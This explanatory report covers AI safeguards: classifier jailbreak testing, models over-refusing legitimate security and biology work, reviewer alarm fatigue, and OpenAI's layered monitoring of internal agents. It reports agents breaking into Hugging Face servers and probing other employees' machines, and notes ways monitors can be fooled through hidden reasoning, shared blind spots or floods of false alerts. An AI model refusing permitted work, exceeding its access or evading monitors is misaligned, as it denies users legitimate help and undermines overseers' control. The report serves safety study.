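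The paper compares four designs. A "serious vulnerability" in the table is a jailbreak that obtained harmful answers to more than five of the testers' target questions.

| Design | Computing for safeguards (2025 design = 100%) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
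| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a small classifier first | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction in computing from the single classifier in the second row to the final system. Compared with the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates the total overhead at roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4, but the refusal rate comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

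The fall in refusals is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first figure comes from the 2025 paper, which used different rules, a different model and a different sample of traffic. When the 2026 team rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The final system refused about a third less than that, and the two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final system. Two-stage checking and the probe therefore explain most of the saving in computing but not most of the fall in refusals. The thresholds probably explain some of the rest, because the 2026 team set them to refuse only 0.1% of a public set of conversations, a tighter limit than in 2025.

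### How testers attacked the new system

Anthropic tested the system by red-teaming, or having people attack it to find its weaknesses. Participants looked for a single strategy that would get Claude to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An AI grader scored each answer against a checklist of the details a harmful answer would contain. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards.

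Over about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, participants found one serious vulnerability, and no strategy worked on all eight questions. At the older design's rate, they would have found about 3.7. If attempts are independent, a system no better than the older design would still have had about a 12% chance of showing one or none. The results are therefore good evidence that the newer, cheaper system is not much weaker than the older one, but less convincing evidence for the nearly fourfold improvement that the rates in the table imply.

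A bounty program can also miss jailbreaks that more determined attackers would find. Participants found no universal jailbreak that got fully detailed answers from the earlier two-stage version, which had no probe. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Who receives the refusals

A service with a low average refusal rate can still refuse one group of users often. Suppose chemistry makes up 0.5% of a service's queries and all the refused queries are about chemistry. If the service refuses 0.05% of queries overall, it refuses one chemistry query in ten. The actual split for Anthropic's system is unknown, but its refusals are probably concentrated in a similar way. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions. In the 2026 research, the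 probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Computer security has the same problem, because defenders and attackers discuss the same things. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every prompt was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting deflections and vague answers as refusals. They refused no requests for help with log analysis, but they refused 34.3% of those about analyzing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening systems (closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them).

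Telling the model that the work was authorized made refusals more likely. Prompts that mentioned the competition or the user's defensive role were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for other prompts. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models learn to distrust such claims because attackers often make them falsely. A model that sees only text cannot check the claims, which is one reason companies verify some professionals separately and exempt them from part of the screening.

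The models in that study date from 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models, but the problem persisted in July 2026. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company's security team wanted AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that commercial models blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days.

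These refusals were mistakes by Anthropic's own standards. Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and the reverse engineering of malware among the harmless uses that Fable 5's classifiers should allow. It deliberately blocks some other security work, such as penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. More accurate classifiers could reduce the mistakes but would not help penetration testers unless Anthropic also changed its policy.

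Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, calls the burden on defenders a "safety penalty". It argues that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response and that most organizations could not have switched so quickly. Attackers avoid the penalty by choosing models that do not refuse them. Talos gives no figures for the delay or for how often models refuse defenders, and it advises organizations to start measuring their own refusal rates. Hugging Face recommended having a capable model ready to run in-house before an incident, but said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

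Some defenders already choose models to avoid refusals. A practitioner at Suzu Labs told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. Talos suggests a gateway that automatically sends refused requests to a less restricted model under the organization's control. This would keep defenders working, but the first model's developer would see nothing after the refused request. If attackers did the same, the developer could no longer monitor the users it most wants to watch.

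Refusals can occasionally help defenders. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* points out that a model's safeguards can reveal where a security problem lies, though this is little help to someone who needs the model to fix it.

### Why Anthropic accepts false positives

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with much broader safeguards than the 2026 classifiers. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to its launch announcement. This rate is not directly comparable with refusing 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries and Fable's safeguards cover cybersecurity as well as weapons.

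Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a disguised harmful request is more likely to be caught, and a minor jailbreak may only get an attacker an answer that was harmless anyway. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

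Anthropic's filtering of Fable 5 went furthest in biology, where it blocked almost all queries at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two reasons. First, misuse could be catastrophic and is hard to distinguish from legitimate work. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Second, more precise classifiers would have taken weeks or months to build, and Anthropic did not want to withhold the model from everyone else in the meantime.

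The break-even formula partly supports this reasoning. If refusing a harmless question costs a user $10 and answering a harmful one would cause $1 billion of damage, refusing is worthwhile whenever the chance that a question is harmful is above about one in 100 million. A threshold that low could justify blocking a whole subject. But a refusal that delays a new medicine costs far more than $10, and refusing a harmful request prevents little damage if the user can get the same help elsewhere.

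In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It nevertheless trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also produced more false positives in routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account, the classifier prevented little harm that other models could not have caused. It may still have been worthwhile for the company, since the government lifted the controls.

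Anthropic often passes a blocked request to a less capable Claude model instead of returning nothing. This fallback makes each false positive less disruptive, but the user still loses some capability. The loss is measurable because Anthropic sells the same model under two names, Fable with strong safeguards and Mythos with fewer. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The cybersecurity safeguards caused the gap, even though the affected tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity. The gap is an example of a capability tax, the loss of usefulness, speed or affordability that a safeguard imposes on a model. The fallback also weakens security. In Anthropic's own tests of attacks on Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

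Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards. In August 2026 it rewrote the biology rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. So most of the earlier biology fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic later decided Fable could answer. Professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology still went to the weaker model. In early tests of Fable 5.2, released in November, the safeguards blocked 55% fewer requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic considers the new safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

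### Removing the ability instead

A developer can avoid some screening by making the model less capable of harm, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data.

If the model then did worse on a hacking test, the lost points would not be quite the same kind of capability tax as Fable's 5.1-point loss, because the developer partly wanted the model to be worse at hacking. The tax would be whatever legitimate users lost, such as help finding flaws in their own systems, and a hacking score would not separate that loss from the intended one.

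Removing training material adds no computation or delay when people use the model, and it requires no access to their conversations. Unlike screening, it still works after a developer publishes a model's weights, when anyone with enough computing power can run the model without the developer's monitors. But it takes the ability away from every user. Anthropic can offer Mythos to organizations it has approved because the model still has the ability, while a developer that had removed the ability would have to train it back in. An attacker with suitable data might be able to do that too if the weights were public.

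## What happens to human reviewers when most alarms are false?

Filters can discard most false flags, but people still have to judge the remaining flags, most of which may also be false. The calculations so far assume that a person who reads a harmful case always recognizes it. Research on nurses, radiologists and airport screeners suggests this assumption is too optimistic.

Alarm fatigue is the decline in people's response to alarms after many false or trivial ones. It comes partly from distrust, because people who find that an alarm is usually wrong respond to it slowly or not at all. It also comes from overload, when alarms arrive faster than people can check them, even if every alarm is correct. People also tend to miss things they rarely find. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it occurs even in experiments without alarms or time limits. Hiring more reviewers would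 relieve overload, but the alarms would be no more reliable and real targets would still be rare.

### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have detailed data on alarms. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors produced about 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

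Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient with weak electrical signals produced 45% of the alarms they checked, so the figure might have been quite different in another month. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research with false alarm rates between 86% and 99.5%, so 88.8% is not unusually high.

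Alarms for more serious conditions were not always reliable. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, were false. Two-thirds of the alarms for asystole, in which the heart stops beating, were false.

Even correct alarms seldom required treatment. Drew and colleagues counted 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device was already correcting it. Only 12 episodes lasted the 30 seconds after which guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12 occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

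Christopher Bonafide and colleagues timed nurses' responses to alarms, which Drew and colleagues had not done. They filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that nearly all of the 11,745 alarms were valid but only 50, or about one in 235, were critical. Nurses typically responded to alarms for lethal rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). They responded in 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alarm that needed action, and in 10.7 minutes if not.

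This pattern could reflect either learned distrust or good judgment, since a nurse who has recently treated a child has reason to think that the child is in danger. An observational study cannot easily separate the two explanations. In either case, the nurses used what they knew about the alarm and the patient to decide how to respond, so the greatest danger lies in alarms that seem routine. Drew and colleagues describe a death, publicized in 2010, in which a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them.

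### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search simulated baggage images for targets. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

One possible reason people miss targets is that, after answering "no target" again and again, they press the button before they have thought about the image. Chen and Howe (2016) explain in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that letting people correct their last answer removes such errors in easy searches but not in difficult ones. In difficult searches, people who rarely find a target seem to stop looking sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report one.

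Reviewers' attention may also drift. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. The result depends on people's own reports, and looking for a T is probably duller than reading what an AI agent did.

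The effect seems to occur in professionals at work too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 test mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing. They missed 30% of the test cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, without the ordinary cases mixed in, and missed 12% of the cancers.

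All six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in the clinic, so those cancers were visible to a trained reader. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment and that no patient's treatment depended on it. But people would probably try harder with real patients, and the radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the experiment.

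People can also miss a rare kind of target while finding common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-scanning game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not professional screeners, and they may have missed the rarest items because they were less familiar with them.

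For AI review, this would mean that people who see nuisances every day and almost never see sabotage could become poor at recognizing sabotage. Their overall detection rate could hide the problem, because it would stay high if they still recognized the nuisances. In the earlier example, two checks on a million sessions gave an 85.5% chance that the one grave session would reach a reviewer. If reviewers missed 30% of such sessions, as the radiologists did with cancers, the chance of catching it would fall to about 60%.

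### Alerts about AI

Corporate security teams already receive many alerts about AI that need no action. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) analyzes about 16.9 million alerts from security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's computers for attacks. Only 0.43% of the alerts, or about 73,000, concerned AI tools and agents, but their monthly number grew almost eightfold between February and June 2026. Of these AI alerts, 94.1% were noise, 5.8% were genuine risks such as a coding agent running with its permission safeguards disabled, and 0.02%, or about 15, were real attacks.

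The figures come from a security company's own customers, and the company decided what counted as noise. It also warns that teams sized for current volumes will soon be short of capacity, and as a business that handles alerts, it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Still, the explanation for the noise is plausible. Coding agents open command shells, read stored passwords and download software as part of ordinary work, and intruders do the same things early in an attack. Analysts who see this every day have good reason to assume that the next case is harmless too. The volumes alone do not show whether analysts have begun to respond more slowly.

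Users of coding agents face a similar problem when an agent asks permission to run a command. A high approval rate is weak evidence that they have stopped reading the requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfectly careful user approves 99.9% of requests and a user who reads none approves 100%. A more useful measure is the share of harmful requests that users approve, which a company could estimate by planting safe imitations of dangerous commands.

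Careful users can also fail if they do not understand what a command would do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a person must understand enough to recognize when to intervene and have the power to do so. They warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

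The hospital and laboratory findings apply only partly to AI review. A nurse can often tell whether an alarm is false by looking at the patient, while a reviewer may have to read a long transcript. But the transcript remains available, and the company can sometimes pause the agent while someone reads it, so a ten-minute delay may matter less than it would for a patient whose heart is failing. Finding a shape in an image also differs from working out why an agent ran a series of commands.

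People who review AI probably also take alerts less seriously when most are false, but a company would need to test its own reviewers to learn how strong the effect is. Unlike a patient's heart, an attacker or a misaligned model could make the problem worse on purpose by setting off harmless alerts until reviewers stopped taking them seriously.

### Reducing and ranking alarms

The most direct remedy is to remove alarms that never lead to action. A third of the alarms that Drew and colleagues checked were for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which guidelines say not to treat. About 95% of these alarms were false, and none coincided with an emergency call for a patient whose heart or breathing had stopped. The manufacturer's default was a silent message, but the hospital had made the alarm audible. Keeping the default would have eliminated 4,361 audible alarms in a month with little apparent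 risk. Drew and colleagues did not test whether nurses would then have responded faster to the remaining alarms.

Silencing AI alerts is riskier because some that look trivial reveal a real weakness. A security team that silenced every alert about ordinary coding agents would remove a lot of noise, but it might also miss warnings about agents running without safeguards.

A short delay can prevent alarms for problems that resolve themselves. In the 16-bed cardiac unit, monitors gave about 200 alarms a day for changes in one part of the heart's electrical signal, and 91% of the changes lasted no more than a minute. Waiting a minute before sounding the alarm would prevent nearly all of these alarms, but staff would learn of the longer changes a minute later. The same delay could be too long for an AI agent that can delete data in seconds.

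Grouping repeated alarms can help when a few sources produce most of them. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days because nobody had adjusted the monitor's settings. Drew and colleagues recommend an alarm only when this condition starts or ends. A company could also combine repeated flags on one AI agent into a single alert. But a combined alert can hide a change in the agent's behavior. If an agent legitimately reads a password 500 times and then sends it to an outside server, a reviewer who sees only "501 password alerts" may miss the transfer.

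Ranking alarms by priority lets people respond quickly to the most serious ones, as the Philadelphia nurses did with lethal rhythms. OpenAI similarly pages staff for its most serious alerts. But cases that the system ranks too low may wait longer than they would have without any ranking, because reviewers have learned that low-priority alerts are usually safe to leave.

Telling people which targets matter most seems to help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets better with unequal rewards than with equal ones, but a target's frequency still affected performance more than its reward did. Wolfe doubts that determination can solve the problem, and said in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over it.

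Training can also improve how people handle alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* tested a manual for intensive care nurses. A response was effective if the nurse checked the type of alarm, interpreted the patient's signs, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9% before the manual to 46.9% afterward. More than half of the responses were still ineffective, with nurses silencing the alarm, responding late, ignoring it or turning it off without investigating.

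### Keeping reviewers alert

Inserting known test cases makes targets less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched 250 displays for a T that appeared in 10% of them. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and revealed the answer after each of these, the students found more of the real targets. They also searched longer before answering "no target", and their false alarms remained rare.

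The improvement did not carry over well to other targets. When students had to look for both T and O, the test cases helped mainly with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Planting examples of stolen passwords might therefore help reviewers notice stolen passwords but not a model that subtly alters a safety test. Companies would struggle to write realistic test cases for the most serious kinds of misbehavior, since they have few real examples to copy.

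Test cases also take time. They made up a sixth of the displays in Becker and colleagues' experiment. At that rate, a team that reads 50 transcripts a week would read about eight planted transcripts and eight fewer real ones. A company needs far fewer if it only wants to measure how much its reviewers miss. Airports already measure this with software that projects fictional weapons onto X-ray images of real bags, and screeners who perform badly must take further training.

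Chen and Howe compared test cases with the Australian practice of having two people read each mammogram. They used simple images in place of mammograms and gave each person about the same number to view under both methods. In their more realistic experiment, the test cases led people to find more targets but also raise more false alarms, so people told targets from harmless images about equally well under both methods. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial. For AI review, the extra false alarms could be worth accepting when a miss would be extremely harmful, but they would add to the work of whoever handles the reviewers' reports.

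Adding a second reviewer doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which having two people search reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. Chen and Howe note that when one person misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. Human reviewers, like AI monitors, can therefore make the same mistakes as each other.

Several other ideas have failed in experiments. Becker and colleagues report that the effect persisted when researchers made people wait before answering, showed them which parts of an image they had not looked at, or split each image in half. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* covers seven methods and reports that only one, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection of rare targets. The bursts also increased false alarms, and Chen and Howe note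 that the effect of the bursts fades within a few dozen images.

Changing the question produced a more promising result. When researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present, the low-prevalence effect disappeared. But people then had to pick something in every image. When other researchers added a second step in which people judged whether the chosen item was a target, the effect returned. A company could still use the method to choose which transcripts in a batch to investigate further, as long as someone then investigates them thoroughly instead of making another quick yes-or-no judgment.

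Airports commonly rotate their screeners, but there is little evidence for any particular schedule. The European Union lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* points out that little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time. Breaks might reduce mind wandering, and the Philadelphia nurses responded more slowly toward the end of the workday. But an AI investigation can take hours, and a reviewer who takes over halfway through may not know which details the previous reviewer found suspicious.

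### Using AI to sort alerts first

AI filters like Anthropic's can reduce overload more than any of these methods, and they should also make harmful cases more common among those that people read. In the earlier example, the second check raised the share of grave sessions from about one flag in 10,000 to one alert in 11. But one in 11 is about as rare as the targets in the low-prevalence conditions that Becker and Dewis tested, so reviewers might still miss more harmful cases than they would if half of the alerts were real.

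The filter also moves part of the risk from people to software. Reviewers cannot catch a harmful case that the filter discards, and they may not notice one whose summary leaves out the important detail. Suppose a filter removed the 94.1% of AI-related security alerts that were noise, along with two of the 15 or so attacks. An analyst who checked 1,000 of the discarded alerts at random would have about a 3% chance of finding either attack. Random checks can reveal a filter's common mistakes. To find rare ones, a company would do better to feed known attacks into the filter and count how many reach a person.

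## How do AI companies monitor their own agents, and what triggers a human response?

AI companies use their own agents to write code, run experiments and help train new models. These agents can often access things that public chatbots cannot, such as internal source code and the computers used to train new models. As of the first half of 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have published anything about how they monitor this work. OpenAI has described its system in more detail, and rebuilt much of it between March and November.

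### OpenAI's system in March

OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, published in March 2026, describes a monitor that ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models. The monitor read whole coding sessions, including what the agent saw, the commands it ran and its written reasoning. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026), the monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes after it ended and graded problems by severity. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that the rest came mainly from custom or local setups.

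Over about five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. IT Brief UK reports that about 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system. If the total was 20 million sessions, about one in 20,000 produced a moderate alert. That is roughly 46 alerts a week, few enough for a small team to read.

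No real session reached the highest severity level. OpenAI reserved that level for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which a model deliberately works toward a hidden aim. The monitor mostly found overeager behavior. For example, some agents tried to upload files to the public internet, but OpenAI saw no sign of any motive beyond finishing the task.

In one case that was harder to interpret, an automated loop asked a model for the time hundreds of times, and the model began replying with instructions to delete files and ignore the developer's rules. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at prompt injection. A reader of OpenAI's account argued that the model was trying to make the questions stop. The transcript would look the same whether the model was confused, which is probably a nuisance, or trying to take control of another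 program, which is more worrying.

The lack of top-level alerts is reassuring only if the monitor would have recognized a severe session. Suppose its misses are independent. If it catches 90% of severe sessions, it would miss two out of two only 1% of the time. If it catches 10%, it would miss 28 out of 28 about 5% of the time.

OpenAI offered some evidence about the monitor's misses, saying that it had flagged every case employees reported on their own, as well as others they had not. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were ten, a monitor that catches only 74% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of flagging them all. With 100 reports, a monitor would need to catch 97% to have the same chance. Employees also tend to report what they notice, so even a perfect score on their reports is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtle sabotage.

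The monitor was also similar to the agents it monitored, so it might share their blind spots, and a scheming model might choose not to report a copy of itself. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system agreed that this was a concern and said the company checked every session several times with different monitors, including older models. That probably helps, although models from the same developer tend to share errors.

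### The expansion in August

A monitor that waits for a session to end can detect harm hours after it happens. If an agent did something harmful in the first minute of an eight-hour session, the March system might not have reviewed it until eight and a half hours later. In the Hugging Face break-in, a security alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to the agents on July 19, eight days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

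The wider requirement that OpenAI announced in August applies only when models use tools. It covers training and evaluations of models at least as capable as Sol, and all use of Astra, including when staff use it for ordinary work. It does not cover less capable models. Limiting the requirement to tool use makes some sense, because a model without tools cannot run commands, though it can still give bad advice.

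OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored (inference is the computing a model does to produce output). The overhead varies a great deal between workloads. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, but the company did not say what share of its computing it monitors. Monitoring would add 2% to OpenAI's total inference computing if that share were 10%, and 10% if it were half.

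The overhead of OpenAI's monitors is far higher than the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports for its latest chat classifiers. But those classifiers detect a few kinds of dangerous information, while OpenAI's monitors must assess whether a long series of commands is legitimate. The monitors also cover far less activity than a public chat service handles, and the harm they might prevent is larger.

OpenAI also changed what counts as most urgent. In March, its example of the highest severity level was scheming. In August, the trigger for a highest-priority alert was a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Such a violation is easier to judge quickly than scheming because it depends on the model's actions rather than its motives. The new trigger also covers agents that break into a system just to finish a task, as the agents at Hugging Face did. But it might miss sabotage that breaks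 no security rule, such as a subtle change to a safety test by a model with permission to edit it.

### From probes to people

The system OpenAI described on October 29 has four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which run at every token the model produces and pass possible problems to the next layer. They use little compute, but they cannot be used to check whether a user approved a command or what a file contains.

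Layer 1 is an AI model that reviews the flagged activity. Layer 2 is an investigative agent, and layer 3 is a further automated investigation. OpenAI's August announcement describes these later stages together. They examine the monitored model's commands, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity, looking for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. Each stage is more sophisticated and uses more computing power than the one before.

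An investigative agent can do more than a model that only reads a transcript. If an agent has deleted a database, for example, an investigator with suitable access could check whether the database was a practice copy. Investigating every flag this way would be wasteful because it takes time and many more steps.

OpenAI's 20% estimate is for the whole system. The invented figures below show how four layers could add up to about that much. The third column shows the computing used for monitoring, relative to the computing that the monitored model used for the same activity.

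| Layer | Share of activity it examines | Cost relative to the monitored model | Added overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1: model-based reviewer | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 2: investigative agent | 0.5% | 10 times | 5% |
| 3: automated investigation | 0.05% | 100 times | 5% |
| Total | | | 20.1% |

In this example, the probes examine all activity and add almost no overhead themselves, but their accuracy largely determines the total. If they passed twice as much harmless activity to the later layers, and those layers discarded the same proportions as before, the total overhead would rise to about 40%. This may be one reason OpenAI's monitoring overhead varies between workloads, since a hacking evaluation probably triggers more flags than a mathematics exercise, even when the model stays within the rules.

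If the probes miss a problem, the session never reaches the later layers. A company could estimate how often this happens by sending a random sample of unflagged sessions directly to layer 1 or 2.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can miss its motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in August that the reasoning does not always accurately reflect them, according to The Next Web. Training a model to avoid reasoning that looks bad can make this worse, because the model may learn to hide its intentions while continuing to misbehave. OpenAI's October account has a section on monitoring agents without encouraging them to obscure their reasoning or evade the monitors. The probes and the record of commands provide some protection, since neither depends on the model describing its plans honestly.

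### How OpenAI tests its monitors

OpenAI tests the monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people look for weaknesses. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only misbehavior that someone noticed. Simulated attacks can cover harms that have not yet occurred, although an unrealistic one may be easier to spot than real sabotage. Traffic audits can find misses that the other tests would not, but they are much better at finding common problems than rare ones.

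After pausing a long-running model, OpenAI tested new monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low-severity. In one of these, the model found that a resource was missing and began exploring other live machines assigned to its user. It also tried, without a good reason, to enter machines belonging to other employees, but failed. The low rating seems fair for what happened, but the attempt might have been more serious if the other machines had been less secure.

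A replay also tends to overstate how well a monitor will handle new problems, because developers may have designed the monitor with the old incidents in mind. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at recognizing the kinds of behavior involved. That was sensible, but a later test on the same incident would provide little evidence of how well the monitor detects unfamiliar behavior.

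### The 30-minute pause rule

Most flags don't require a person to stop anything, but for the highest-priority alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want the work to continue. When staff are uncertain, they pause the work without having to agree on how bad the outcome would be. Without the rule, a team that could not decide might leave a dangerous job running while it looked for more evidence.

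The break-even formula can justify this even when most alerts are false. Suppose a pause costs $100,000 in idle computers and lost time, while letting a real attack continue would cause $100 million of damage. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above about one in 1,000, so staff should pause the job even when they are 99% sure the alert is false.

But the rule is affordable only if false alerts are rare or staff can clear most of them. At $100,000 each, one unnecessary pause a week would cost $5.2 million a year, and ten a day would cost $365 million. Frequent false alerts could also cause alarm fatigue, and researchers waiting for their jobs to resume might press reviewers to clear alerts too quickly. OpenAI could check for this by tracking how often staff clear alerts that later prove correct.

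The rule also allows more time than its name suggests, because a job can run for an hour before anyone pauses it, even if the alert meets OpenAI's 30-minute target. This is still much better than a review that starts only after a session has ended.

### Control Room

A decision to pause is useful only if staff can find the job and stop it. Research jobs can run on many machines under different teams, and what looks like a single experiment may involve hundreds of agents. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that tracks every research workload in which a model produces output, including training, evaluations and data processing. The system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

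凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how OpenAI stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as terminated. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

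The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the instruction, not when the misbehavior begins. If an alert takes 30 minutes and staff spend another 30 investigating it, Control Room accounts for less than 1% of the total delay, so making it faster would help little. It would help more when software makes the decision, because the 35 seconds could then be most of the delay. An agent that runs a command every five seconds could run seven more in that time, and stopping its output cannot undo the commands it has already run.

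By November, some responses had become automatic. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's monitors can either raise an alert or pause a job directly, depending on the risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, including sandboxes for models at the research stage. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that models are trained without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

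An automatic stop makes sense for a clear rule, such as one barring a training job from internet access. Software can detect a forbidden connection without assessing the model's motives. The connection might be an engineer's mistake, but the job should stop in that case too. Automatic stops are harder to justify for actions that are often legitimate, such as reading a password or deleting a file.

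Control Room is also "fail-closed", meaning that if it fails, or if someone shuts it down or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it controls until service returns. According to 凤凰网, this protection covered all research on frontier models by November, and OpenAI was extending it to other research.

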